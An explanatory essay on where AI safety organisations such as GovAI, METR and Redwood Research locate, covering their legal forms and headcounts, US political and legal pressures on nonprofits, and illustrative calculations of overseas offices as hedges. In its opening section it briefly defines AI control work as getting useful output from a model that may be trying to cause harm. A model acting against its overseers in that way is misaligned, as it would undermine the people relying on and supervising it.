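# Where AI safety nonprofits and evaluators locate, and whether political risk decides it

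## What it means for a safety organisation to be based somewhere

AI safety organisations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and look for ways to prevent it. Some are teams inside the companies that build the systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some belong to governments. The rest are independent, and most of these are small nonprofits less than ten years old, clustered in a few cities. Their independence is much of their value, since a company has an interest in how tests of its own products turn out. But it also leaves them dependent on donors, visas, tax status and access to other people's models, and a government can interfere with any of these. The question is whether that risk affects where they incorporate, hire and open offices, or whether they simply go where researchers, money, AI companies and officials already are. The answer depends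 first on what counts as a location.

### The organisations and their legal forms

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. One is METR, founded in 2023 and best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete without help. Research nonprofits develop safety methods. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. Training programmes bring new people into the field. MATS pairs newcomers with mentors for a first research project, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians. Policy institutes advise governments and companies on rules for AI. These categories overlap, since the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a policy institute that also runs a large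 fellowship programme.

American nonprofits of this kind are usually 501(c)(3)s, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from income tax and lets American donors deduct their gifts. A new project often starts without that status, under a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that receives the money and employs the staff on the project's behalf. A safety organisation can also be a business. A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

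### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figure for 2022 was 400.

The total covers company teams and government bodies as well as independent groups. Subtracting the AI companies on the list (about 110 people) and the government bodies (about 135, more than half of them at Britain's AI Security Institute) leaves roughly 850, which still includes university groups and several start-ups. Evaluators are a very small part of it. Only three organisations are listed under evaluations: the British institute with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. A few groups under other headings also test models,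 but METR and Apollo, the two independent specialists, had only about 50 staff between them, so a move by either would noticeably change where independent evaluation is done.

The author used the AI tool Gemini Deep Research to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated their headcounts. Readers soon found that some estimates were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 people, put its technical staff at about 18. The same researcher pointed out that the list omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety work without calling it that. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, listed with 25 staff, thought that perhaps a quarter of their work was relevant.

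The undercount is probably the larger error. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of which harms AI research covers, identified 1,282 safety papers accepted at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. That is about two papers for every technical researcher on the 2025 list, and many of those researchers don't write for conferences. A good deal of safety research must therefore come from people outside the listed organisations.

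By the spring of 2026 nobody had published a reliable successor to the 2025 count, though MATS was paying for a fuller census of organisations, staff and spending. The more recent evidence is piecemeal. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. In November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed about 60 people, including visiting researchers, compared with 40 in the 2025 count. Two growing organisations are too few to represent the field, but 1,100 is now more likely to be too low than too high.

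### Five meanings of "based in"

When people call an organisation "London-based", they may have any of five facts in mind.

A safety organisation's legal seat, staff and funding can be in different places. The legal seat is the country or state whose law created the organisation and whose regulators can close it or change its tax status. Where the staff live determines whose visa and employment rules apply to them. Offices usually follow the staff, but an organisation with many remote workers can have people in places where it rents nothing, and an office can open before many staff work there. A London institute that relies on grants from an American foundation also depends on American tax law and on the foundation's standing with the American government.

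Evaluators also have a need specific to this field, which is access to models to test. The most capable models run on servers that their developers own or rent. Testers send tasks to the model over the internet or work inside the company for a time, so they can live in one country and examine a model held in another. But access lasts only as long as both the developer and the governments with power over the developer allow it.

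These distinctions hardly matter for a small group whose founders, donors and offices are all in one city, but they start to matter as the organisation grows. GovAI is a good example because its documents are unusually detailed.

### GovAI, an American charity with its main office in London

Many people think of GovAI as British, and its history partly supports this. GovAI dates its founding to Yale University in 2016, but it became a centre at the University of Oxford in 2018 and stayed in Oxford after leaving the university in 2021. In April 2025 it moved to King's Cross in central London, where GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) places its "main office".

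GovAI is legally American. Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor until 2024, when GovAI separated from it and became two organisations, each with its own staff and board, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The parent is a US 501(c)(3). It wholly controls the British body, which is a company limited by guarantee, a nonprofit form without shareholders. One purpose of this arrangement is to keep both bodies within the aims that US tax law counts as charitable, so US tax law limits what the London company may do. The parent's registered office is in Newark, Delaware, according to GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), while GovAI's working offices are in two other cities.

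| Component | GovAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal seat | United States, with a controlled subsidiary in England |
| Staff | London and Washington, some in San Francisco, others remote |
| Offices | London and Washington |
| Money (2025) | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and smaller donors |
| Models under test | Held by AI companies; GovAI mainly does research and gives advice, so it depends on them less than an evaluator does |

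While GovAI was still under its sponsor, it reported that most of its funding to that point had come from Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. GovAI therefore had American funding well before it had its own legal seat in the United States.

Dating an organisation's move can be as difficult as deciding where it is based. According to the short history on GovAI's website, it left Oxford in 2021 "to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit". GovAI did relaunch as a nonprofit that year, but for the next three years it was under the authority of Effective Ventures' trustees, and the recommendations of its own advisory board were not binding. The website's date is therefore three years too early for GovAI's legal independence. Similar errors are possible when matching any organisation's moves to political events, because an announcement, a legal change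 and the arrival of staff can be years apart.

### Kinds of location decision, and what it costs to undo them

Choosing where to found an organisation tends to settle more at once than any later decision about location, and it is the easiest to make because there is nothing yet to move. After that, whatever the organisation already has in a place makes it harder to go elsewhere.

An established organisation can add an overseas arm, meaning an office, subsidiary or sister organisation outside the country where it does most of its work. GovAI's permanent Washington office, announced in November 2026, is one example, even though the parent's legal seat is also in the US. An organisation can also shift the balance of its staff without opening or closing anything. GovAI (2026) hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. If the London office stayed the same size, that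 hiring could turn a mainly British workforce into a mainly American one without an announced move.

Exit is a much bigger step, which means moving both the legal seat and most of the staff out of a country. GovAI came closest in 2018, when it was a small academic group and moved from Yale to Oxford. Its 2024 reorganisation was not an exit, because it created an American parent while the British staff stayed in Oxford.

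These decisions vary widely in how easily an organisation can reverse them. GovAI tried out Washington with a 13-person fellowship in autumn 2025, and could have chosen not to run another if it had gone badly. A remote hire is nearly as easy to start but harder to undo, because undoing it affects someone's job.

A proper office is a larger commitment, because a tenant who leaves early does not get back the money spent fitting it out. GovAI spent about 10 percent of its $6.07 million budget on facilities and equipment in 2024, or roughly $0.6 million. In 2025, when it moved to London, it spent about 20 percent of $11.9 million, or roughly $2.4 million. Part of that increase reflects a bigger organisation in a more expensive city, and part went on fitting out the new premises.

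Moving an organisation's staff is harder than moving its office. When GovAI announced its relocation from Oxford to London, it warned of disruption for its staff, even though some people commute that distance daily. A move between countries also involves visas, partners' jobs and children's schools. Moving back would disrupt staff again, so an organisation that has relocated them once will not lightly ask them to return.

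A legal seat is easy to establish but slow to change. Registering a subsidiary is mostly paperwork, but taking over an organisation's whole legal and administrative life requires more than that. When GovAI left its sponsor, Effective Ventures, it had to turn an advisory board into a governing one, and its operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly to take on work the sponsor had done. An American charity that wanted to leave the country would face a further obstacle. The assets of a 501(c)(3) remain bound to charitable purposes even if it closes, so the founders cannot simply take the endowment with them.

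A subsidiary that already has staff, a bank account and a board makes a later exit somewhat easier, but the parent still controls the subsidiary. GovAI's British company could separate only if the American board agreed or was unable to prevent it.

### Where the organisations are now

The 2025 count has no column for location, but most of the larger organisations in it have well-known main sites, which give a rough map. This map misses people who work away from those sites.

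The San Francisco Bay Area has the densest cluster of independent technical groups. METR, Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Constellation (a shared research centre) are all in Berkeley. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 69 staff across the four. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered across the bay in San Francisco.

London depends more on the state. The largest organisation listed there is the government's AI Security Institute, with 75 people in technical and policy work. GovAI has 40, and the London Initiative for AI Safety and its related programmes have 10.

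Washington is a policy city with a small headcount on this list. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, has 20 people, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, has 10.

Among the smaller centres, Cambridge in England has the Leverhulme Centre, and Montreal has LawZero, a research nonprofit with 10 staff that began in 2025. Brussels looks large only because the count includes the European AI Office, a regulator with 50 staff. In Beijing, the list includes a 10-person research group at Peking University and a five-person governance institute. These figures almost certainly understate the city's total, because the count missed many Chinese groups.

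## Political risks and what moving abroad would protect

A government could obstruct an AI safety organisation by challenging its tax exemption, restricting its foreign funding, demanding its records or attacking its reputation. It could also refuse visas to the staff or restrict the models they test. American officials used or threatened several of these methods in 2025 and 2026, but the most severe actions were against nonprofits in other fields. AI safety groups faced calls for investigations, hostile publicity and, in one episode, subpoenas from an AI company.

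### Loss of tax exemption

Losing 501(c)(3) status could make an American charity more expensive to run and to fund. This threat became more specific on 27 August 2026, when the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of several left-leaning nonprofits, including the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Aides close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were reportedly drafting a "blueprint" for revocations, and officials hoped to finish much of the work before the November midterm elections. Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock demanded a copy of the blueprint in a letter dated 2 September, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published.

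None of the three named organisations works mainly on AI safety, but a later demand came closer to the field. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate tax-exempt groups. They alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using such groups to stir up opposition to American data centres.

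President Trump has treated opposition to data centres and concern about AI safety as one cause, though they are different. In September 2026 he posted that "the people that say AI is going to destroy the World", along with those who object to data centres, were revolutionaries for an evil cause. The journalist Klippenstein (2026) collected this and similar posts in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*. Many safety researchers say that AI could destroy the world, so Trump's description fits them better than the congressmen's does.

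Wyden and Warnock pointed out that senior officials who ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer commit a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law also makes revocation slow. The IRS must first examine the charity, which can then appeal inside the agency and go to federal court, according to Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026). A safety organisation would therefore probably have some warning, and could leave some of its preparations until an examination had begun. But nervous donors might leave in the meantime, which would hurt the organisation even if it kept its exemption.

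### Money that crosses borders

Many safety organisations outside the United States depend on American grants, so a US limit on foreign grantmaking would hurt them. American foundations must already check a foreign recipient more carefully than a domestic charity. A president can go much further by imposing sanctions, which make it illegal for Americans to pay a named person or organisation. Trump imposed them on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in February 2025. A group that tests AI models is an unlikely target for sanctions. Recent official complaints about nonprofits have mostly concerned money coming into the United States.

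In February 2026 the Nebraska Attorney General (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate American groups that receive money from foreign charities for possible breaches of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). This law requires anyone who does political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or person to register with the department and disclose the work. According to the request, more than 150 groups had received money from five foreign organisations. An earlier letter from 26 state attorneys general had singled out two groups that work on energy and climate.

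Six House members extended the argument to AI in July 2026, when they asked the Justice Department in a letter whether organisations that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Their examples were Chinese and Russian state media and the network around Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in China who funds left-wing groups. They named no AI safety organisation, but several AI policy institutes write about export controls, and an investigator who took the request literally could ask them who pays for that work.

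Some of METR's income comes from abroad. It lists the British government's AI Security Institute and a pooled fund run by the German charity Effektiv Spenden among its supporters. It also has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which it describes as a small part of its income. The Foreign Agents Registration Act mainly concerns people who act under a foreign principal's direction, or whose activities a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part", so METR's position looks fairly safe. A Washington office funded entirely by a London parent would be easier to accuse of acting as a foreign agent.

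### Investigations by Congress and the Justice Department

GovAI has already faced that accusation. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI had broken FARA, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Cruz objected to GovAI's comments to federal agencies, its meetings with policymakers and a conference it was holding in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. He called GovAI's American branch "merely a shell subsidiary with a 'virtual office'".

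Senator Cruz seems to have had GovAI's structure backwards, since its American charity is the parent, but his case rested more on who ran the organisation than on its legal structure. GovAI's director lived in Britain, and most of its officers and board members were foreign citizens. Being legally based in the US did not stop Cruz from calling the organisation foreign. An American group that moved its leaders to London would give its critics the same argument.

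A senator's letter cannot open a criminal case, and the Biden administration still ran the Justice Department when Cruz wrote. Later, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz used the committee's authority to demand answers from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit that works on privacy and AI policy, about whether it had used federal grants to promote state AI laws. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* gives his reasons. The Forum was vulnerable because it took federal money, and an organisation can avoid that risk by declining government grants, without moving abroad.

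The executive branch came closer to threatening AI's critics in September 2026. On 14 September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Two days later the Justice Department reminded the public that unregistered foreign agents risk up to five years in prison. Klippenstein reads the reminder as a threat to opponents of AI. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) notes that the reminder named nobody, did not mention AI and promised to respect free speech. The reminder's timing supports Klippenstein's reading, but its wording does not. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* that criminal enforcement had been "relatively quiet" since the previous year.

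Other nonprofits have faced harsher action than reminders. The Justice Department indicted the SPLC on fraud charges in April 2026, Politico (2026) reported. In July the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, a left-wing activist group in New York with links to Singham. *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the committee wanted the group's contracts and communications with foreign entities and information about its donors and grant recipients. A similar demand to an AI safety group with offices in two countries would cover much of its ordinary correspondence.

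### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

AI safety groups have received subpoenas too, but from a company, OpenAI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing it over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In August 2025 OpenAI used that lawsuit to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, an AI policy group that had supported SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) says the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee.

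At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI. OpenAI asked for donor information and every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, a summary of other outlets' reporting. Calvin and others said OpenAI also asked for private messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's case, and they called this intimidation.

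OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, disagreed. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was normal (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

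Kwon's explanation fits Encode better than the six groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. A company that suspects a hidden funder does have to question groups that deny having one, but that would not explain an interest in a state bill. Answering the subpoenas was expensive for very small organisations, whatever OpenAI intended. Some of the groups reported legal delays and said insurers had refused to cover them. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the subpoenas were still worrying nonprofit leaders months after OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025.

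### The September 2026 attacks on METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to assess AI companies' models. Meanwhile, senior Pentagon officials were attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation.

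Private critics soon led attacks on METR by name. On 14 September Bass (2026), a commentator on X, called for a congressional investigation into what he described as a network around Anthropic. Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds Anthropic stock that by Bass's figures was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The foundation also funds much of the AI safety field, so Bass concluded that METR's funders need Anthropic to prosper and that METR cannot judge the company fairly.

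A week later the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, published a long article on the field. In its summary, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR "Anthropic's favored 'third-party evaluator'" and accuses METR's chief executive of advocating "fringe ideological positions like open borders". It also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its funding from the US government. The article argues more broadly that AI safety experts, like the people who policed speech on social media, are a partisan group posing as neutral referees.

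These claims have little bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate. A chief executive's opinion on immigration does not affect how long an AI agent can work without help, and RAND's federal income is not METR's. The charge of favouritism is more serious because METR depends on AI companies for access to their models.

METR's description of its funding answers part of what the two critics allege, though METR did not write it as a reply to them. METR says that it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, or gifts at their direction. This contradicts Bass's statement that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". METR's list of supporters does not include Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and some of the money comes through pooled funds. METR acknowledges using large amounts of free computing credit from the companies.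 Bass has therefore pointed to a possible indirect conflict of interest, but he has not shown that it changed any of METR's findings.

METR kept its access to Anthropic despite the attacks. On 15 October, 24 days after the Foundation's article, the company announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The administration whose officials were denouncing effective altruism had therefore attached its name to a pledge that creates more work for groups like METR. But a company under political pressure could give that work to other evaluators. Anthropic was already using the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

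Hostile publicity can come before official action. Politico reported that the head of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, had been briefing Trump administration officials for months and had handed out material on the SPLC. The report shows that a private group's research on a nonprofit can reach senior officials, but it does not show that this led to the indictment.

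### What an office, a separate entity or exit would protect

An overseas office is part of the same legal entity as the American headquarters. A separate foreign entity has its own legal seat, board and bank account. It gives real protection only if the American organisation does not control it, so GovAI's British company would not provide it.

| Pressure | What it exposes | Overseas office | Separate foreign entity | Full exit |
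|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of US tax exemption | Legal seat and money | No protection | Keeps its own status | Ends the risk by giving up the exemption |
| US limits on grants abroad | Money | May lose transfers from headquarters | Loses American grants | Loses American grants |
| Foreign-agent inquiries | Staff and money | Adds foreign contacts to explain | US colleagues may look like its agents | Continues if US political work continues |
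| Official subpoenas | Staff and records | No protection | Protects records the US body cannot obtain | Strong for foreign staff, weaker for Americans |
| Company subpoenas | Staff and records | No protection | Protects records the US body cannot obtain | Strong for foreign staff, weaker for Americans |
| Public campaigns | Reputation, then money and access to models | No protection | Little protection | Little, and critics may call the group foreign |

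Moving abroad helps most against subpoenas. American courts and committees can usually make an American organisation produce records kept in a foreign office, because the organisation controls them. They have much less power over a foreign body with foreign staff. A company such as OpenAI would normally need a foreign court's help to get documents from one. English courts will order specific documents for an overseas lawsuit but refuse requests for everything on a subject. The protection is weaker for Americans who emigrate, since a US court can in some circumstances order a citizen abroad to give evidence.

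Moving abroad would have done little to protect Encode. It was campaigning on a Californian bill, which is hard to do without people in California. OpenAI also served one of its subpoenas on Calvin personally, and a London address for the organisation would not have changed where he lived. A determined company could also sue a London group in the English courts.

Moving abroad protects an organisation least against threats to its funding. A separate British charity would survive if its American affiliate lost its tax exemption, but American donors generally cannot deduct direct gifts to it. A US limit on foreign grants would hurt the British charity and not the American one. An organisation worried about such a limit therefore has reason to keep a legal entity in the United States, while one worried about losing its exemption has reason to set one up elsewhere. Having both gives some protection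 against either threat, provided each can raise enough money of its own.

### Risks in Britain and the European Union

An organisation that leaves the United States comes under another government, which has its own ways to interfere. British charities may campaign for a change in the law only as a means of pursuing their charitable aims. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, does not allow political activity to become a charity's only continuing activity. A research institute that sometimes proposes legislation could easily comply with these rules, but a group that exists to win a treaty on advanced AI might have to forgo charitable status and its tax relief.

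Unlike the IRS, the Commission can also suspend a charity's trustees once it has opened a formal inquiry, and it can remove them if it finds serious misconduct or mismanagement. Trustees can challenge these decisions before a tribunal. The Commission is independent of ministers, which makes political misuse less likely, but an American group that moved to escape a hostile regulator would come under one with more control over who runs the group.

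The danger varies by country within the European Union. In 2017 Hungary passed a law that made civil society groups register as foreign-supported if they received more than a set sum from abroad, including American grants, and display that label on their websites and publications. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the law illegal in June 2020, and Hungary repealed it the following year. Hungarian groups could therefore turn to a court above their national government, which no American charity can do, but they waited three years for its ruling.

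An AI safety group would be more likely to choose Brussels or Paris than Budapest, and neither Belgium nor France has copied the Hungarian law. But suspicion of foreign influence extends beyond Hungary. In December 2023 the European Commission proposed EU-wide registration for organisations that lobby on behalf of governments outside the Union. Although an ordinary grant from a private foundation is not the same as a foreign government's lobbying contract, a newcomer funded almost entirely from California would have to explain the difference, much as GovAI had to explain its British staff in Washington.

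### When an overseas arm is worth its cost

An overseas arm can serve as a hedge, a costly step that lets some of the work survive if the risk comes true. A simple calculation shows how likely the danger must be to justify one on political grounds alone. All the figures here are illustrative. Let *p* be the chance in any year of a government action that disables the organisation, *L* the loss if that happens, *s* the share of the loss that the arm would prevent, and *C* the arm's yearly cost. The arm pays for itself if

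*p × s × L > C*

Suppose the bad event would cause a loss of $20 million and the arm would prevent 30 percent of that, or $6 million. The arm costs $0.6 million a year, about what GovAI spent on all its facilities and equipment in 2024. It is therefore worth having if the yearly chance of the event is above 0.6 ÷ 6, or 10 percent. At 10 percent a year, the organisation would have a 41 percent chance of suffering the event within five years.

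The result depends heavily on how much work the arm could save. A London office might have its own lease and staff but still rely on the same American foundation and models as headquarters. If it could save only 5 percent of the work, it would prevent a loss of $1 million, and the threshold would rise to 60 percent a year. An organisation facing that risk would expect to lose its American operations within about two years and should be planning to leave.

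Shared funding makes the lower figure realistic for many groups. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. If a hostile government obstructed that funder, a foreign office on the same grant would run short of money when its headquarters did. A British or European donor would do more to help the office survive than a longer lease would.

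| Kind of arm (illustrative) | Yearly cost | Share of work saved | Yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed office with its own donors and models it can still test | $0.6 million | 30% | 10% |
| Staffed office that relies on the same US money and models | $0.6 million | 5% | 60% |
| Registered entity with a board and bank account but no staff | $0.05 million | 5% | 5% |

A foreign entity without staff can therefore be a better hedge than a full office, even if it saves very little. It would mainly save time, because the organisation would not have to find directors and persuade a bank to open an account during a crisis. The assumed 5 percent is generous if the entity has no donors of its own.

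Risks in the destination country barely affect whether an office there is worthwhile as a hedge. If the London office had a separate 5 percent chance of being unavailable when needed, the threshold in the first case would rise only from 10 to 10.5 percent. Destination risks matter much more to an organisation that leaves entirely, because it gains only the difference between the two countries' risks. Cutting the yearly risk from 10 to 6 percent would save an expected $0.8 million a year, before subtracting the costs of moving and of losing colleagues who stayed behind.

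A foreign arm could also make trouble at home more likely, as Cruz's complaint about GovAI suggests. If foreign ties raised the yearly risk by one percentage point, the organisation's expected losses would rise by $0.14 million a year, and the threshold for the well-funded office would rise to about 12 percent.

There are too few cases to calculate *p*. The official actions described here against named AI safety groups were requests and accusations, and none of them disabled a group. On that evidence, 60 percent a year is far too high, and even 10 percent looks high for a technical research group. *p* could be higher for an advocacy group that opposes the administration by name, or for any group if the Treasury's reported plans extend to similar organisations.

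Political risk does not have to justify the whole cost, however. If the London office also helped with recruitment and contact with British officials, and these benefits were worth $0.5 million a year, the hedge would have to justify only the remaining $0.1 million. A yearly danger of about 1.7 percent would be enough to justify that.

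## How to tell whether politics caused a location decision

Political risk caused a location decision if the organisation would have chosen differently without that risk and with everything else the same, including the people it could hire, its donors and the rent. The different choice could be another city, but it could also be opening the same London office two years later, or opening it without registering a separate British company.

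Politics caused a location decision if the organization would have chosen a different place without the political concern. Showing that people worried about politics isn't enough, because a board can discuss a hostile senator at length and still pick the city it would have picked anyway. Politics doesn't have to be the main reason, though, since a minor worry can change the outcome of a close decision.

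Visas involve both politics and hiring, so they need a separate rule. A long-standing quota on skilled workers counts as a hiring constraint. The fear that officials will tighten the quota, or turn away people whose views they dislike, counts as political risk. For example, an American group that opens a London office because it expects a new ban would be responding to political risk, but a group that opens an identical office because of the old quota would not.

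### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can observe what an organisation would have done under a friendlier government, so the test has to be indirect. Each explanation for a move leads to different expectations about when the organisation moves, where it goes and what it moves first.

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | What moves | Who moves first | How the destination is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
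| Political risk | After a threat to similar groups, or before one that seems likely | Away from the threatening government | Legal seat, money and records, perhaps before any staff | Leaders and foreign nationals, who are most exposed | Legal protection, stable politics, donors outside the threatened country |
| Talent | When a good candidate will not relocate, or a training programme produces a group of them | Towards universities and existing clusters | Staff, then a legal entity to employ them | New hires | Number of candidates, visas, jobs for partners |
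| AI companies | When a company opens an office or grants access | Towards San Francisco and London | Staff who test models | Evaluators and engineers | Distance from the companies' offices |
| Funders | Around the time of a large grant | Towards the funder's country | Legal seat and tax status, perhaps without staff | Directors and fundraisers | Tax relief for donors, contact with them |
| Government clients | After a contract, a new law or a new public institute | Towards capital cities | A small office | Policy staff | Distance from officials |

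London fits every row of the table, at least for an American organisation, because it has strong universities, Google DeepMind, wealthy donors, a government testing institute and its own courts. A new London office is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. Unusual combinations of choices are better evidence. If an American group set up a British charity with an independent board and its own donors before it had any British staff, neither hiring nor closeness to AI companies would explain it well. British donors who wanted tax relief might, and the date of their first gifts would help test that explanation.

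The timing of a move can mislead. Official threats and actions against American nonprofits came so often in 2026 that almost any office opened that autumn followed one within weeks. Organisations also take months to plan an office, and they seldom publish when they decided. A cautious organisation might even leave before any event that would explain the move. In a 2020 discussion among people worried about the future of the United States, one participant argued that anyone who expects their country to fall apart within ten years should leave now, because nobody can reliably time a departure for the last month.

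The direction of a move can also mislead, because political pressure can push an organisation towards the government that threatens it. Senator Cruz called GovAI's American branch a shell with a virtual office, which gave GovAI a reason to open a physical office in Washington. In the table, such an office would count as a pursuit of government contacts, which could also be a reason for opening it.

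Comparing organisations in the same city avoids some of these problems. A technical research group and an advocacy group in Berkeley face the same rents and similar visa rules, but the advocacy group has more to fear from a hostile administration. If political risk drives location, advocacy groups and foreign-led policy institutes should set up more entities abroad than technical groups of the same size. The comparison would be rough because there are so few organisations, but it would not depend on anyone's stated motives.

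### Why published reasons are weak evidence

An organisation that fears a government has good reasons not to say so. It could offend officials it hopes to advise, alarm its donors and staff, and give critics something to quote. A group accused of serving foreign interests would be especially unwise to say it was moving money abroad to protect it from American officials. It can instead say that it is opening a London office to hire excellent researchers, which is probably also a real reason for the move.

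An organisation's published reasons for a move can be strong evidence against a political motive only if organisations are usually candid about political fears. Those with the most to fear are the least likely to be candid. Suppose, for illustration, that politics is decisive in 30 percent of moves, that 20 percent of the organisations making those moves admit it, and that no other organisation claims a political motive. If an announcement doesn't mention politics, the chance that politics was decisive falls only from 30 to about 26 percent. If 80 percent admitted it, the chance would fall to about 8 percent.

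An advocacy group might present an ordinary expansion as an escape from persecution, because it can raise money by describing itself as under attack. Board minutes or a plan written before the decision would be better evidence than a public announcement, whether it exaggerates or downplays the role of politics. A list of rejected sites would be too, because it could show that the organisation gave up its best hiring location for a legally safer one.

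### What company and tax records can show

Legal changes are harder to hide than motives. Companies House, the British company register, publishes each company's date of incorporation, registered office, directors and, in most cases, who controls it. A company must report a new director within 14 days, so board changes appear quickly. Staff numbers appear more slowly because a private company normally has nine months after the end of its financial year to file accounts.

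American charities report their foreign work on Schedule F of Form 990, the annual return that larger charities file with the IRS and must make public. A charity generally completes the schedule if it earned or spent more than $10,000 on activities abroad that year. The schedule lists the number of offices and workers in each region and the amount spent there. The regions are broad, so offices in London and Paris would both appear under Europe. Grants to foreign organisations appear without the recipients' names, although Schedule R, another part of the return, lists related organisations and the country where each has its legal seat. The information also arrives late, since a charity that opened an office in January 2025 could, with an extension, report it as late as November 2026.

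These records are most useful for establishing the order of events. A British company that hires people within months of registering was probably set up to employ them. One that has directors but no employees for three years looks more like a hedge. It could also have been set up for a hiring plan that was later abandoned, since an American group normally needs a British entity before it can sponsor British visas.

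Many preparations would leave no trace in either place. An organisation can take legal advice, store copies of its data abroad or get a donor's promise to fund a successor without filing anything. It can also employ someone overseas through another company's payroll. A project under a fiscal sponsor is even harder to follow, because the sponsor's return combines the foreign work of all its projects. An organisation may therefore have prepared a good deal without any public record of it, and the records that do exist never include the reason.

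### When hiring pays for the hedge

When an office serves as a political hedge, its value for recruitment can cover part of its cost, as in the earlier calculation, and sometimes all of it. This makes it hard to tell why the organisation opened the office. Suppose again that a London office costs $0.6 million a year and that the organisation values the political protection at $0.2 million. Whether that protection changes the decision depends on how much the office's other benefits are worth.

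| Yearly value of hiring and other benefits (illustrative) | Decision with no political risk | Decision with political risk | Did politics decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 million | Open | Open | No |
| $0.5 million | Do not open | Open | Yes |
| $0.3 million | Do not open | Do not open | No |

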